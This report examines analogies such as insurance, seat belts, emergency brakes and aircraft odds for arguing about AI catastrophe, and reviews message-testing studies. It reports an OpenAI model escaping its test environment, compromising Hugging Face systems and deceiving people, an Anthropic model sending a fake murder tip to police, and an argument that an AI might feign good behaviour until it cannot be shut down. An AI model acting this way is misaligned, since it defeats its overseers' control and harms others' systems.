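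An article in Lawfare defends precaution without relying on odds. It points out that governments have regulated climate change, pandemic risks and genetic modification although they could only estimate or guess at the dangers. When a technology creates a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, it says, policymakers can use a "maximin" rule, choosing the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad. This rule can justify paying much more than insurance does. The household from the earlier examples, with wealth of 100 and a 1% chance of losing 90, would pay at most 2.28 for full cover, but under maximin it would pay almost 90, because the rule ignores how unlikely the loss is.

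### Milk, washing machines and seat belts

Seat belts seem to be rare in attributed arguments about AI. A similar argument compares AI with everyday household products that are subject to safety rules. "Right now, your washing machine is subject to more safety rules than AI," Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told the BBC in October 2026, according to Reuters' *Microsoft president says milk faces more regulation than AI* (2026). He added that every carton of milk in a grocery store is subject to safety rules and inspection.

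*Microsoft’s Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK* (Constantin, 2026) describes three measures Smith had in mind. One was an emergency brake. Another was a legal duty to report incidents, so that victims would learn if an AI agent had broken into their systems, as they already do after a data breach. The one he called most important was about whether government evaluators should approve the most advanced models before release, as inspectors and regulators already do with milk and passenger aircraft.

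Smith's comparison shares the main feature of a seat-belt frame, which is to present precaution as a routine part of using something. People don't generally regard milk inspection as alarmist or as a step towards banning milk. But inspection, unlike a seat belt, can keep a dangerous product off the market. A government that took the comparison literally could refuse to approve a particular AI model while letting the industry continue.

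Smith's claim about washing machines also depends on the country. Reuters notes that the European Union already regulates AI by level of risk, while Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release under voluntary agreements. Smith's employer, Microsoft, also sells AI, so it benefits from comparing AI with products that everyone expects to stay on sale. That doesn't make the comparison wrong, but it may help explain why a company would choose it over one that suggests stopping.

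Some campaigners do want to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that could significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, organised a statement calling for a ban. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, the ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that development could be safe and strong public support for it. In November 2026, Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* criticised a bill for such a ban from Senator Bernie Sanders, objecting that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would prohibit.

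An advocate who compares AI safety to seat belts in effect agrees with Reason that development should continue, since people wear seat belts in order to drive. Supporters of a ban would answer that a seat belt doesn't help in a crash that kills everyone.

### Stopping a machine and stopping an industry

Smith has talked about brakes since at least August 2023, when Fortune (2023) quoted him comparing AI controls to circuit breakers and to the emergency brake on a school bus. He wanted humans to be able to slow down or turn off AI that runs critical infrastructure. His 2026 proposal was similar but also covered AI that controls autonomous devices. The companies running the models would control one brake, and the cloud infrastructure the models run on would have another. *Microsoft Pres Says Milk Is More Regulated Than AI* (Leong, 2026) reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella,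 also urged an emergency brake.

This kind of brake stops a system that is already running. People also use the word for slowing the development of the next system, which this kind of brake does not do. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic said they had "hit the brakes" on development because of safety concerns, then resumed work with new safeguards. In July 2026 both companies had supported a call for governments to coordinate a way of slowing risky jumps in capability.

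In September 2026, state legislators Alex Bores of New York, Daniel Didech of Illinois and Scott Wiener of California asked the leading AI companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework". According to a California Senate press release, the request followed reports that OpenAI agents had evaded safeguards and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The legislators called this behaviour a "warning shot", which, unlike a comparison to insurance, implies that the danger has already appeared.

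Braking slows a car regardless of what other drivers do, but a company that stops developing AI alone may only lose its place to a competitor. Axios describes this situation as a prisoner's dilemma, because everyone benefits if everyone slows down, but each company has a reason to keep going. A brake is therefore a better comparison for a shutdown switch than for a pause, unless every company has to observe the pause.

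An AI's shutdown switch may not work like the brake on a bus, because an AI, unlike a bus, might resist being stopped. The campaign group PauseAI argues in *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI* that an AI much smarter than people could predict that they might turn it off, and behave well until it was certain they no longer could. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), the computer scientist Stuart Russell says he works on designing AI systems that are "happy to be turned off". If he is right that such systems still need designing, complying with a law that requires an emergency brake would be harder than passing it.

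### Who would board the plane?

The historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin opened their March 2023 New York Times essay, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, by asking readers whether they would board a plane if half the engineers who built it put the chance of a fatal crash at 10%. The figures came from a 2022 survey of more than 700 AI researchers. By the essay's account, half of them gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

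Others have used the plane comparison with different numbers. PauseAI asks whether readers would join a test flight with a 14% chance of crashing, a figure it gives as AI researchers' average estimate of the chance of "very bad outcomes" from superintelligence. The Texas Orator (2024) cites a study in which the median researcher gave 5% and almost half gave more than 10%. All these figures could describe the same set of answers, because a few very high estimates pull an average above the median. An advocate can therefore choose 5%, 10% or 14% as the plane's chance of crashing without misreporting anything. In November 2026, the commentator BrooklynDad_Defiant! still used the comparison in *Would You Board a Plane With a 10% Chance of Crashing?*, citing a single Nobel laureate's estimate of 10 to 20%.

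Insurance comparisons concede that the disaster is unlikely and argue for taking precautions anyway. The aircraft comparison, by contrast, works because 10% is an appallingly high risk for a flight. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) assumes about 100,000 commercial flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident in 10 million flights. He suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. A 10% risk is a million times higher.

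Price's limit does not specify what counts as a flight. If a flight is the release of one AI model, a thousand releases at the limit would carry a total risk of about one in 10,000. If a flight is the whole development of AI, the total risk allowed would be a thousand times lower. Price mainly uses the figure to argue that people who dismiss the risk from AI need much stronger evidence than people who want to take it seriously, because the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

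Advocates who ask the aircraft question don't all want the same policy. Harari and colleagues wanted to "buy time" and let society absorb AI at a safe speed. PauseAI wants to pause development. Russell was talking about a superintelligent system that nobody has tested and that must work perfectly forever, and he said people shouldn't board unless they are "absolutely sure that everyone has done their job".

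The comparison also assumes that a passenger who refuses to board is safe. One participant in a LessWrong discussion, *How reasonable is taking extinction risk*, argues that an AI company's decision depends on what would happen if it didn't build. Suppose a company believes that its own system carries a 10% risk of extinction and a rival's carries 15% (both figures are invented). If the rival is certain to go ahead and whoever builds first determines the outcome, staying out raises the risk from 10% to 15%. If all the companies can agree to stop, staying out lowers it to almost nothing. Two people who accept the same odds can therefore disagree about whether the company should build, because they disagree about whether anyone can stop development.

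The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa objected to the numbers soon after the essay appeared, arguing that estimates of flight safety are based on well-understood physics and data, while estimates for AI are not.

### Motors, and cars sold as freedom

In a statement to the US Senate, the AI researcher Andrew Ng argued against regulating large models, writing that it made as much sense as regulating high-horsepower motors. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a small one, but in his view the danger depends on the application, so governments should regulate uses such as medical diagnosis rather than the underlying technology. Seat-belt rules fit this principle because they apply to cars rather than engines.

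The weakness of Ng's comparison is that a motor does nothing until somebody builds a machine around it, while an AI model can act before it is part of a finished product. According to Constantin, Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that one of its models had sent a fake murder tip to police during testing. Rules that applied only to finished products would come too late to prevent an incident like that.

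In *The Car Was Sold as Freedom. AI Was Sold With a Warning*, the engineer Wittasek (2026) imagines presenting the car to the public only by its harms. It kills about 39,000 Americans a year, some 7,000 of them pedestrians, and has killed more than four million people since the first death in 1899. He writes that anyone would refuse such an invention, yet people have already accepted it. Sellers promised freedom, but he argues that this promise was never what made the car ordinary. He credits the thought experiment to the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who asked law students whether they would accept a god's gift that made life more pleasant but took a thousand young lives a year. Nearly all refused. Calabresi then asked how the gift differed from the car, which was killing about 55,000 Americans a year at the time.

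This is a fair criticism of the aircraft comparison, which gives the odds of a crash but nothing about the destination. Wittasek also notes that the first airmail service killed 32 of its roughly 230 pilots, or 14%, the same figure as PauseAI's, and pilots still flew. But they faced that risk over their whole time in the service, not on each flight, and people on the ground did not share it.

The history of the car can also be used to argue for waiting for experience before making rules. New York passed the first American law requiring people to wear seat belts 85 years after that first death, when drivers and officials had decades of accidents to learn from. Price replies that people can't rely on trial and error to learn about a new risk of this kind. Most Americans survived even the worst year of car accidents and could still pass laws afterward. The argument for waiting is therefore much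 stronger for AI harms that resemble car accidents, such as a bad medical diagnosis, than for extinction.

### Is the catastrophe unlikely?

Several prominent researchers would not call the chance of disaster small, though the insurance comparison assumes it is. Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI from human feedback and sits on OpenAI's board, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) quotes him warning of "a meaningful risk" within six to twelve months. He gave no percentage in either case, and a takeover would not necessarily kill everyone.

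In a September 2026 post, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade" and called this his personal view. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes the post and criticises it for lacking data. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that people who work on AI safety put the chance of extinction within a decade at 10%, 20%, 50% and sometimes 99%. It objects to critics who treat these people's case as a bet on a tiny chance of an enormous payoff, on the grounds that 10% is an ordinary probability.

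Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls human extinction the most likely outcome of rushing to build AI smarter than people. They compare the book's title to what someone would say on seeing a friend lift a vial of poison.

Other experts think the danger is much smaller or more distant, though they don't always give a number. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* argues that AI companies are not very close to a system that could threaten humanity, but accepts that they must eventually deal with the risk. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, treat AI as a technology like electricity or the internet and reject the idea that it is something like a separate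 species. They wrote in April 2025, before the much more capable systems of 2026, but they object to how people imagine AI as well as to forecasts of its progress. The journalist Carl Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, worries more that some people will use AI to oppress and kill others.

If the household has logarithmic utility and a probability p of losing 90 of its 100, the highest premium it would pay for complete protection is 100 × (1 − 10^−p).

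| Chance of losing 90 out of 100 | Expected loss | Most the household would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.009 | 0.02 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| 1% | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| 5% | 4.5 | 10.9 |
| 10% | 9 | 20.6 |
| 50% | 45 | 68.4 |

At 10%, the household would give up a fifth of everything it owns. "Insurance" suggests a modest payment, so the word understates what someone with Hubinger's estimate has reason to support. It suits Yudkowsky and Soares's view even less, because people who expect a house to burn down with everyone inside get everyone out or stop whoever is lighting the fire, rather than buy a policy.

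The fire insurance comparison also leaves out who is creating the risk. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", Franzen reports. A homeowner insures against a danger that nobody chose, whereas Coxon was describing companies that endanger other people for a possible reward. Someone who shares his view might reasonably ask why the public should pay for the insurance.

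*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) was a sceptical response to a statement from the same year that compared AI extinction risk to pandemics and nuclear war. It argued that if the industry leaders who signed the statement thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres immediately. It inferred that most of them believed the danger was some way off. It is harder to infer this about people who now say the danger may be three or ten years away. Some of them may keep working because they expect a less careful company to take their place if they stop.

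For people who put the risk far lower, the word "insurance" overstates the case for precautions. At odds of 1 in 10,000, the household would pay at most 0.02, and a precaution that cost 1 would be worth buying only if the chance of loss were above about 0.44%. The word also implies that the hazard is a recognised one, like fire, and that only its odds are in question. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute how the hazard is described, so they could reject the policy without being careless about risk.

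An advocate who thinks the risk is high can still use the insurance argument honestly by saying "even if the chance were only one in a thousand", as the forum post did. But a listener who agrees on those terms has accepted a premium of at most 0.23, while an advocate who believes the risk is 10% may want up to 20.6, about ninety times as much.

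## What have tests of AI risk messages found?

Nobody knows whether the insurance comparison persuades people to accept even that smaller premium. No published test of AI risk messages appears to have included a comparison with insurance, seat belts or any similar precaution. Most researchers have tested which AI harms to talk about, so their results are only indirect evidence of how people would respond to an insurance message.

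Tests of AI risk messages have also measured success in different ways, including concern about a risk, willingness to act on it (such as by signing a petition or writing to a representative), and support for a particular rule. Someone may support mandatory AI testing when a pollster asks about it but never raise it with a politician.

Five sets of tests are the most relevant to this report. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked Americans to choose between messages about different harms. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, compared harms in a randomised trial, which it describes in ZNetwork's *The data center fight is going global*. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) covers ways of explaining biased AI to the public. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative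 and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups that heard scripts about AI risk. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, had people write stories in which a distant policy problem disrupted their own lives.

| Test | Who ran it | Participants | How they saw the messages | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues, October 2025 | Seismic Foundation, Blue State, Centre for Future Generations | 1,063 Americans | Random sets of four from 18 messages | Most and least compelling message |
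| Trial of 11 arguments, March 2026 | Social Change Lab | 3,467 British adults | Random assignment | Willingness to act |
| Survey experiments, 2022–23 | FrameWorks Institute | 7,867 Americans | Random assignment to one message or none | Beliefs about AI bias, support for AI rules |
| Dial tests, July and August 2026 | Engagious | Focus groups of conservatives and liberals | One script in July, a revised one in August | Ratings and comments |
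| Two writing experiments, 2026 | University of Michigan | 1,007 and 894 adults | Random assignment to personal writing, a ready-made story or unrelated writing | How close a risk felt, policy attitudes |

### Which harms make people act?

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages would make people sign a petition or contact their local representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst.

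This method forces people to make trade-offs. In its simplest form, a message's score is the share of its appearances in which people chose it as the most compelling, minus the share in which they chose it as the least compelling. Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so one that people picked as best 1,050 times and as worst 700 times would score 0.1. But every question produces one best and one worst message, so the scores average about zero however persuasive the messages are. Even if all 18 messages would get people to write to a representative, the least popular one would have a negative score.

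The result shows which arguments people prefer, but not whether a message about extinction would mobilise anyone, because the study had no control group that saw no message and participants didn't have to sign or write anything. People may also like a message that doesn't change their views, as happened with the medical comparison for climate change.

Trippenbach and colleagues slightly overstate their results in the abstract, where they call existential risk the lowest-performing theme across all demographics. In their detailed results, it ranked fourth of six among 18-to-24-year-olds. They attribute its poor showing to people's reluctance to think about death, difficulty grasping exponential growth and lack of experience of such a disaster, but the message test did not measure any of these.

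Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well and appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. So mentioning extinction, or the idea of losing control of AI, may weaken a message more than mentioning catastrophe in general. An advocate could, for example, apply the insurance comparison to an AI-assisted biological attack and leave out extinction.

Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that the theme of a message mattered more than the tactic, such as telling a story or appealing to consensus. An insurance comparison is a tactic, so if the same pattern held, adding one to a message about extinction would probably not make it more effective than a message about jobs, though it could still improve the extinction message.

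Social Change Lab tested 11 arguments, including environmental damage, algorithmic bias, surveillance and extinction. Environmental harm made people most willing to act and extinction made them least willing. Job losses, the harm people mention most often without prompting, reportedly scored 58 on the trial's index, compared with 100 for environmental harm and 14 for extinction. If each participant read only one argument, each group had about 315 people, which is enough to distinguish the top of such a ranking from the bottom but not to determine the order of arguments with similar scores.

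The two studies had similar results for extinction but not for jobs. This may be partly because they surveyed people in different countries and Trippenbach and colleagues did not include an environmental theme. The outcomes they measured may explain more of the difference. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected the risk to political action and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Such people might well choose a message about jobs as the most compelling but take no political action.

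Social Change Lab also found that anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action, ahead of fear and anxiety. This correlation doesn't prove that making people angry makes them act, since angry participants may have been more politically active to begin with. It still gives some reason to doubt that the insurance frame would prompt action, because a comparison meant to make precaution feel ordinary is unlikely to make anyone angry.

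Some funders of this research have a stake in its results. Social Change Lab's funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, lists Climate Emergency Fund among the lab's recent donors. That fund has since put more than a third of its 2026 grants into groups organising around data centres and AI. Random assignment keeps donors' preferences from biasing the comparison between arguments, but those preferences could still affect which arguments the researchers chose and how strongly they worded each one. Trippenbach and colleagues also said openly that they wanted to mobilise the public for AI regulation.

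### Support that already exists

Social Change Lab's proposal described a "mobilization gap" between the many people who worry about AI and the few who do anything about it. Polls have found broad public support for AI safety measures. *UK Compass*, which reports on a December 2025 survey by Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, found that 85% of British adults wanted stronger laws to make AI safe and secure. In the United States, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports that 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems.

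Suppose 850 people in 1,000 support stronger laws and 20 of those supporters write to their representative (the figure of 20 is invented). If a message won over another 30 people and they wrote at the same rate, it would produce less than one extra letter. A message that changed nobody's mind but got another 20 supporters to write would double the number of letters. A campaign needs to win new supporters when it faces a close referendum, and to get existing supporters to write when politicians are ignoring a popular demand.

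The insurance frame seems better suited to winning policy support than to mobilising people. It gives doubters a reason to agree to a precaution, but it doesn't convey urgency or a next step. However, many doubters already agree. *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, a set of five studies with 2,147 participants in the United States and China, reports that participants considered preventing extinction a priority that deserved far more resources, although the median American estimate of the chance of extinction this century was only 5%. Those participants already seem to accept the reasoning behind the insurance comparison, at least when society as a whole bears the cost.

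High support also leaves little room for a message to raise it. *California AI Compass*, a 2025 survey of 1,400 Californians, measured support for several policies before and after giving respondents more information. Support for privacy protection started at 81%, so no message could have raised it by more than 19 points. It rose to 86%, and support for civil rights protections rose from 73% to 80%. The second time, respondents may have been giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

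Support has more room to rise when a question is less favourable or mentions a cost. The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59%, for national security testing of the most capable models, to 78%. The questions differed in format and in what they proposed, so the 19-point range does not isolate the effect of wording. The institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that voters preferred required review of the most capable models to voluntary review by nearly three to one.

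In Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* (2025), 62% of American voters wanted strict rules to make AI safe and fair "even if it slows innovation", while 20% preferred fewer rules even if that increased the risk. Slower innovation is a premium in the sense used here, and most voters accepted it without hearing the word "insurance". But they answered without knowing how much slower innovation would be. A voter might accept a few months' delay to a new chatbot but object to a delay of several years to a medical treatment. A test of an insurance message would be harder and more useful if researchers stated how much innovation would slow.

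Messages about catastrophe may affect policy views even if they score low for mobilisation. An argument could come last for willingness to act, as extinction did in Social Change Lab's trial, and still win some support for a law.

### The Hugging Face incident

The Engagious tests give the closest look at how people who support safeguards respond to hearing about catastrophe. In a dial test, participants rate a message moment by moment as they listen. Engagious held one round on 28 and 29 July 2026 and another on 13 and 20 August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. It doesn't name a client or say how many people took part.

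The plan was to begin with AI's present problems, use the credibility this earned to introduce catastrophic risks, and then propose regulation. Participants considered six policies:

- Energy Department tests of AI systems
- compulsory incident reports
- a kill switch
- stronger export controls on AI chips
- freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing
- more public say over data centres

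In July, participants supported all six policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. This could encourage advocates of the insurance frame, which asks people to support precautions even if they aren't worried about a catastrophe. It could also mean the frame is unnecessary. Incident reports and a say over data centres would help with problems that already worried participants, so they could support these policies without deciding that an unlikely disaster is worth protecting against. They might not support a measure that only prevents catastrophe, such as delaying a powerful model whose present uses seem harmless.

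The July script did not make catastrophe seem plausible. Its argument was that people should worry because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI, had warned about the risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

After more details came out about the Hugging Face incident, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings in the August round with a simple account of how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, broken into other systems and deceived people. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the account had a sizable persuasive effect and that talk of future risks no longer seemed like fearmongering.

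The incident is a plausible explanation for the change, but the comparison can't isolate its effect because Engagious also rewrote other parts of the script between rounds. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users had not applied to themselves, with a claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. The new script also included an acknowledgement that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and participants responded by bringing up films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*. This acknowledgement may have made some sceptics more receptive before the story began.

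Removing the executives could also have helped, since listeners may wonder why people who fear a technology keep building it. In the California survey, Silicon Valley executives had a net favourability of −10 and Musk −21, though those figures are for Californians in general, not conservatives specifically. A cleaner test would compare versions with the incident, with the warnings and with neither, keeping the rest of the script the same.

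The groups were also small. If each round had 20 conservatives, the margin of error would be about 22 points on any percentage near 50% and about 31 points on a change between the rounds. Focus groups are better at revealing how people reason than at measuring how many agree. In these groups, conservatives seemed to want evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe before they would consider how likely one was.

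That is a problem for an insurance message that starts by conceding that the disaster is unlikely. Homeowners already know that houses burn, because they have all seen or heard of one that did. The July participants still needed persuading that an AI disaster could happen. An advocate could describe the incident first and then argue for insurance against something worse, just as a small kitchen fire might prompt the neighbours to check their cover. But a listener who accepts that a model escaped its test environment may still doubt that a model could kill everyone.

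Describing the incident also makes the danger look less remote, as melting Arctic ice did for Shultz. People who accept that AI has already escaped control may want stronger action than the modest precautions an insurance comparison suggests.

Engagious also found that conservatives accepted government regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation". An insurance message that is vague about the policy might do badly with them. Some conservative men worried that nothing would bind China if the United States restrained itself, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement. Comparing the country to one careful homeowner does not address that worry. Liberals also liked the specific measures, but one woman asked "Who's regulating the regulators?" and some expected companies to flout the measures or government to enforce them badly.

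*UK Compass* tested five policy messages on a much larger sample and reached a compatible conclusion. The best-scoring messages named someone responsible, described a tangible consequence and proposed a clear remedy. Hopeful messages without a named actor or concrete plan scored well while people were listening, but their scores fell sharply when people thought again. The typical insurance comparison offers a remedy but nobody to hold responsible, because a house fire is usually bad luck. An advocate could name someone by saying that AI companies should pay the premium, but this would make the message angrier and less like ordinary household prudence.

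*UK Compass* also warns that persuasion won't reach the public if it starts from politicians' metaphors of AI as a journey or a race. People describing AI in their own words talked more about brains, machines, monsters and fakes. This shows which images come to mind unprompted, but it doesn't show that other images fail to persuade. An insurance comparison could make sense to people even if it isn't how they talk about AI.

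### Comparisons that explain bias

The FrameWorks Institute tested comparisons it had chosen to explain how AI reproduces prejudice. Its research included 8,255 people in interviews, group discussions and surveys between 2022 and 2024. In December 2022, interviewers showed 50 people metaphors that compared AI to an amplifier, steroids, a telescope, a film plot, a credit score, a rigged game and a woodworking saw, but none that compared AI rules to insurance or a seat belt.

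The saw metaphor is the closest to a safety comparison. A saw's user has to set the angle and depth carefully, and an early mistake takes the groove further and further off course. By analogy, developers should correct AI "early and often". Like the insurance frame, the metaphor supports taking care in advance, but the danger is an error that grows during ordinary use, not a severe, unlikely loss.

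One survey message resembles a seat-belt frame more closely. It describes AI as a regular part of life that filters spam, warns of bank fraud and recommends films, and ends with a call to be careful that AI does not cause harm. Like a seat-belt frame, it is written on the assumption that people will keep using the technology. But it does not include a comparison with a familiar precaution, and the institute wrote it for research on bias, so a test of it is not a test of a seat-belt message about catastrophe.

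The design would suit such a test, though. FrameWorks randomly assigned people to read a short message for at least 30 seconds or to go straight to the questions. It then measured support for policies such as independent audits of training data, and told respondents that some policies might mean higher state or federal taxes, which is roughly like mentioning an insurance premium. It also asked about halting AI development at existing companies until an independent assessment was complete. Researchers could give one group the message about everyday AI and another the same message with a sentence about seat belts. If the comparison works as its users hope, it should raise support for audits. It might also lower support for a halt, because it implies that development should continue.

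### Making a distant disaster feel close

Advocates also hope that a familiar comparison will make a remote risk easier to take seriously. Ashkinaze and colleagues tried a more elaborate approach to this, an AI system that helps people write about a future disaster in their own lives. Participants answered questions about themselves, and the system used the answers to write the start of a story. It then suggested short continuations as they typed.

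Neither of their two experiments was about AI risk. In the first, participants spent about six minutes on a story in which cuts to medical training grants delayed their appointment with a specialist by 14 months. In the second, the story was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their daily life. The researchers compared these participants with people who read a ready-made story on the same subject, and with people who used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table gives the effect of the personalised writing in standard deviations.

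| Outcome and comparison | Science funding | Satellite cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness of the risk, against the ready-made story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness of the risk, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, against the ready-made story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, against unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

Personalised writing made both risks feel closer by similar amounts, but it clearly changed policy attitudes only on satellites. Reading a ready-made story also made the risks feel closer, but it changed policy attitudes even less. Subtracting one row from another shows that, compared with unrelated writing, reading a story increased closeness by about 0.44 and 0.52 standard deviations. Its effect on policy attitudes was about −0.06 for science funding and 0.13 for satellites.

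Ashkinaze and colleagues expected a larger effect on attitudes in the satellite experiment because the subject divides people less. They also changed the questions, from two items about science funding to seven sliders about satellites, so the subject may not account for the whole difference between the experiments. In the first experiment, personalised writing improved attitudes by 0.32 standard deviations more than the ready-made story did among people who knew little about science funding, and by almost no more among the rest. This approach might once have suited AI catastrophe, but people who have since heard a lot about the subject may be harder to persuade.

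An earlier experiment, described in *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, did concern AI. In 2023, the researchers used ChatGPT to draft stories about AI risks, then edited them for consistent length and tone. They concluded that vivid stories may be effective in drawing attention to the risks, particularly if they put a human face on them. This finding supports using stories to raise concern, but it is weaker evidence on whether concerned readers would accept the downsides of a precaution.

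The insurance comparison makes the payment familiar, since most readers know what it is like to pay a premium, but it doesn't make the disaster personal or vivid in this way. It might therefore be more persuasive to people who already believe in the risk but hesitate over the cost than to people who can't imagine the risk at all, like the conservatives in July. Researchers could check this by giving some participants a story about an AI disaster, some the insurance comparison and some both, and then asking about a policy with a stated cost. Extinction leaves no daily life to write about, so the story would probably have to describe a smaller disaster, such as an AI system shutting down the participant's bank or hospital.

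## Does insurance language sound less alarmist?

The idea that insurance language sounds calmer than other warnings comes mainly from a study of newspapers. Painter (2013), in *Climate Change in the Media*, argued that coverage of climate change mostly emphasized disaster or uncertainty, and that the language of risk would be more helpful. The public often mistakes scientific uncertainty for ignorance, which makes it seem sensible to wait for proof, while stories of disaster put some people off. Someone who talks about risk can admit the outcome is unknown and still compare the consequences of acting with those of doing nothing.

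Painter expected people to understand this language because they already deal with risk when they insure a house, consider a medical treatment or pay into a pension for 40 years. He describes how the climate scientist Stephen Schneider asked audiences who owned a home, who had ever had a house fire and who had fire insurance. Very few had had a fire, but most had insurance. John Gummer, a former Conservative environment secretary in Britain, made the same point in a 2013 talk called "even ostriches have third-party insurance".

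It is hard to accuse Schneider of exaggerating, because his evidence was that people in his audience had bought insurance, even if mortgage lenders had required some of the policies.

Painter wrote that risk language might be a good, "or at least a less bad", way to communicate with the public. He told Donald that intuitively it could work, but that more research was needed (*Roulette, insurance policies and loading the dice*, 2013).

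Painter's category of risk language was also much broader than insurance. It included "loading the dice" and playing Russian roulette with the climate. He quotes the economist Nicholas Stern, who asked whether people wanted to play with one bullet or two. One bullet in a six-chamber revolver gives a one-in-six chance of death, which is not a calming image. Even if risk language in general reassured readers, researchers would still need to test insurance language separately.

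### What the 82% figure counts

Painter's team analysed about 350 articles from three newspapers in each of six countries: Australia, France, India, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States. The articles covered IPCC reports from 2007 and 2012 and the melting of Arctic sea ice. The team recorded which of four frames each article contained. The percentages below come from the book and from the Reuters Institute's *Study* (2013).

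| Frame | Articles containing it | What counted |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster, or implicit risk | 82% | Rising seas, floods, food or water shortages, displaced people |
| Uncertainty | Nearly 80% | Sceptics' views, ranges of projections, words such as "may" |
| Opportunity | 27% | Mostly benefits from letting emissions continue |
| Explicit risk | 26% | Stated probabilities, the word "risk", talk of insurance or betting |

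The 82% figure is therefore the share of articles that contained a disaster narrative anywhere. Scientific American's *Climate Change Is Not All Disaster and Uncertainty* misreported it as the share framed in terms of "disaster" and "uncertainty". At least 60% of articles must have contained both frames.

An article could count as using the disaster frame without sounding alarming, since a sober paragraph about future floods was enough. The disaster frame appeared in the headline or first few lines of 44% of articles and set the dominant tone in well over half. Explicit risk set the dominant tone in only three articles.

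The choice of subjects probably raised the disaster figure, because reports on climate impacts and melting ice are largely about harm. Journalists were also following their sources, as about 70% of the articles on IPCC reports quoted scientists or scientific reports describing some kind of disaster. Half of the articles on the 2012 report, whose title included the words "managing the risks", contained the explicit risk frame. But Painter's *Disaster, Uncertainty, Opportunity or Risk?*, which studied television coverage of the IPCC's next reports in five European countries, found that frame hardly present, although the IPCC had emphasised risk management. Disaster was again the strongest frame. That study was small, with only 13 news bulletins covering the reports, according to the Reuters Institute's *Disaster Averted?*.

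All these figures describe what news organisations published, and Painter did not measure how anyone reacted. In their Scientific American article, the three researchers argued that disaster coverage might do some good because people remember tragic events and gradually see a pattern in them, as smokers' friends and families eventually did.

### Do frightening messages backfire?

In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who thought warnings about climate change were exaggerated rose from 31% in 1997 to 48% in 2010, according to Medical Xpress (2010). The polls can't show whether frightening messages caused the increase.

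*Apocalypse Soon?* (Feinberg and Willer, 2011) proposes a way in which alarming warnings might lead people to doubt a threat. Many people believe that the world is just, orderly and stable. A catastrophe that will hurt innocent people threatens this belief, and they can protect it by deciding that the catastrophe isn't real.

Feinberg and Willer's first experiment involved 97 students at the University of California, Berkeley, whose belief in a just world they had measured. Among students who held this belief strongly, scepticism about climate change increased after a dire message that offered no solution and decreased after a dire message that offered one. Feinberg and Willer concluded that less dire messages might work better, but both messages in this comparison were dire, so the result is better evidence for offering a remedy than for softening the threat. An insurance message always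 offers a remedy, so it might benefit from this effect whether it sounds calm or urgent.

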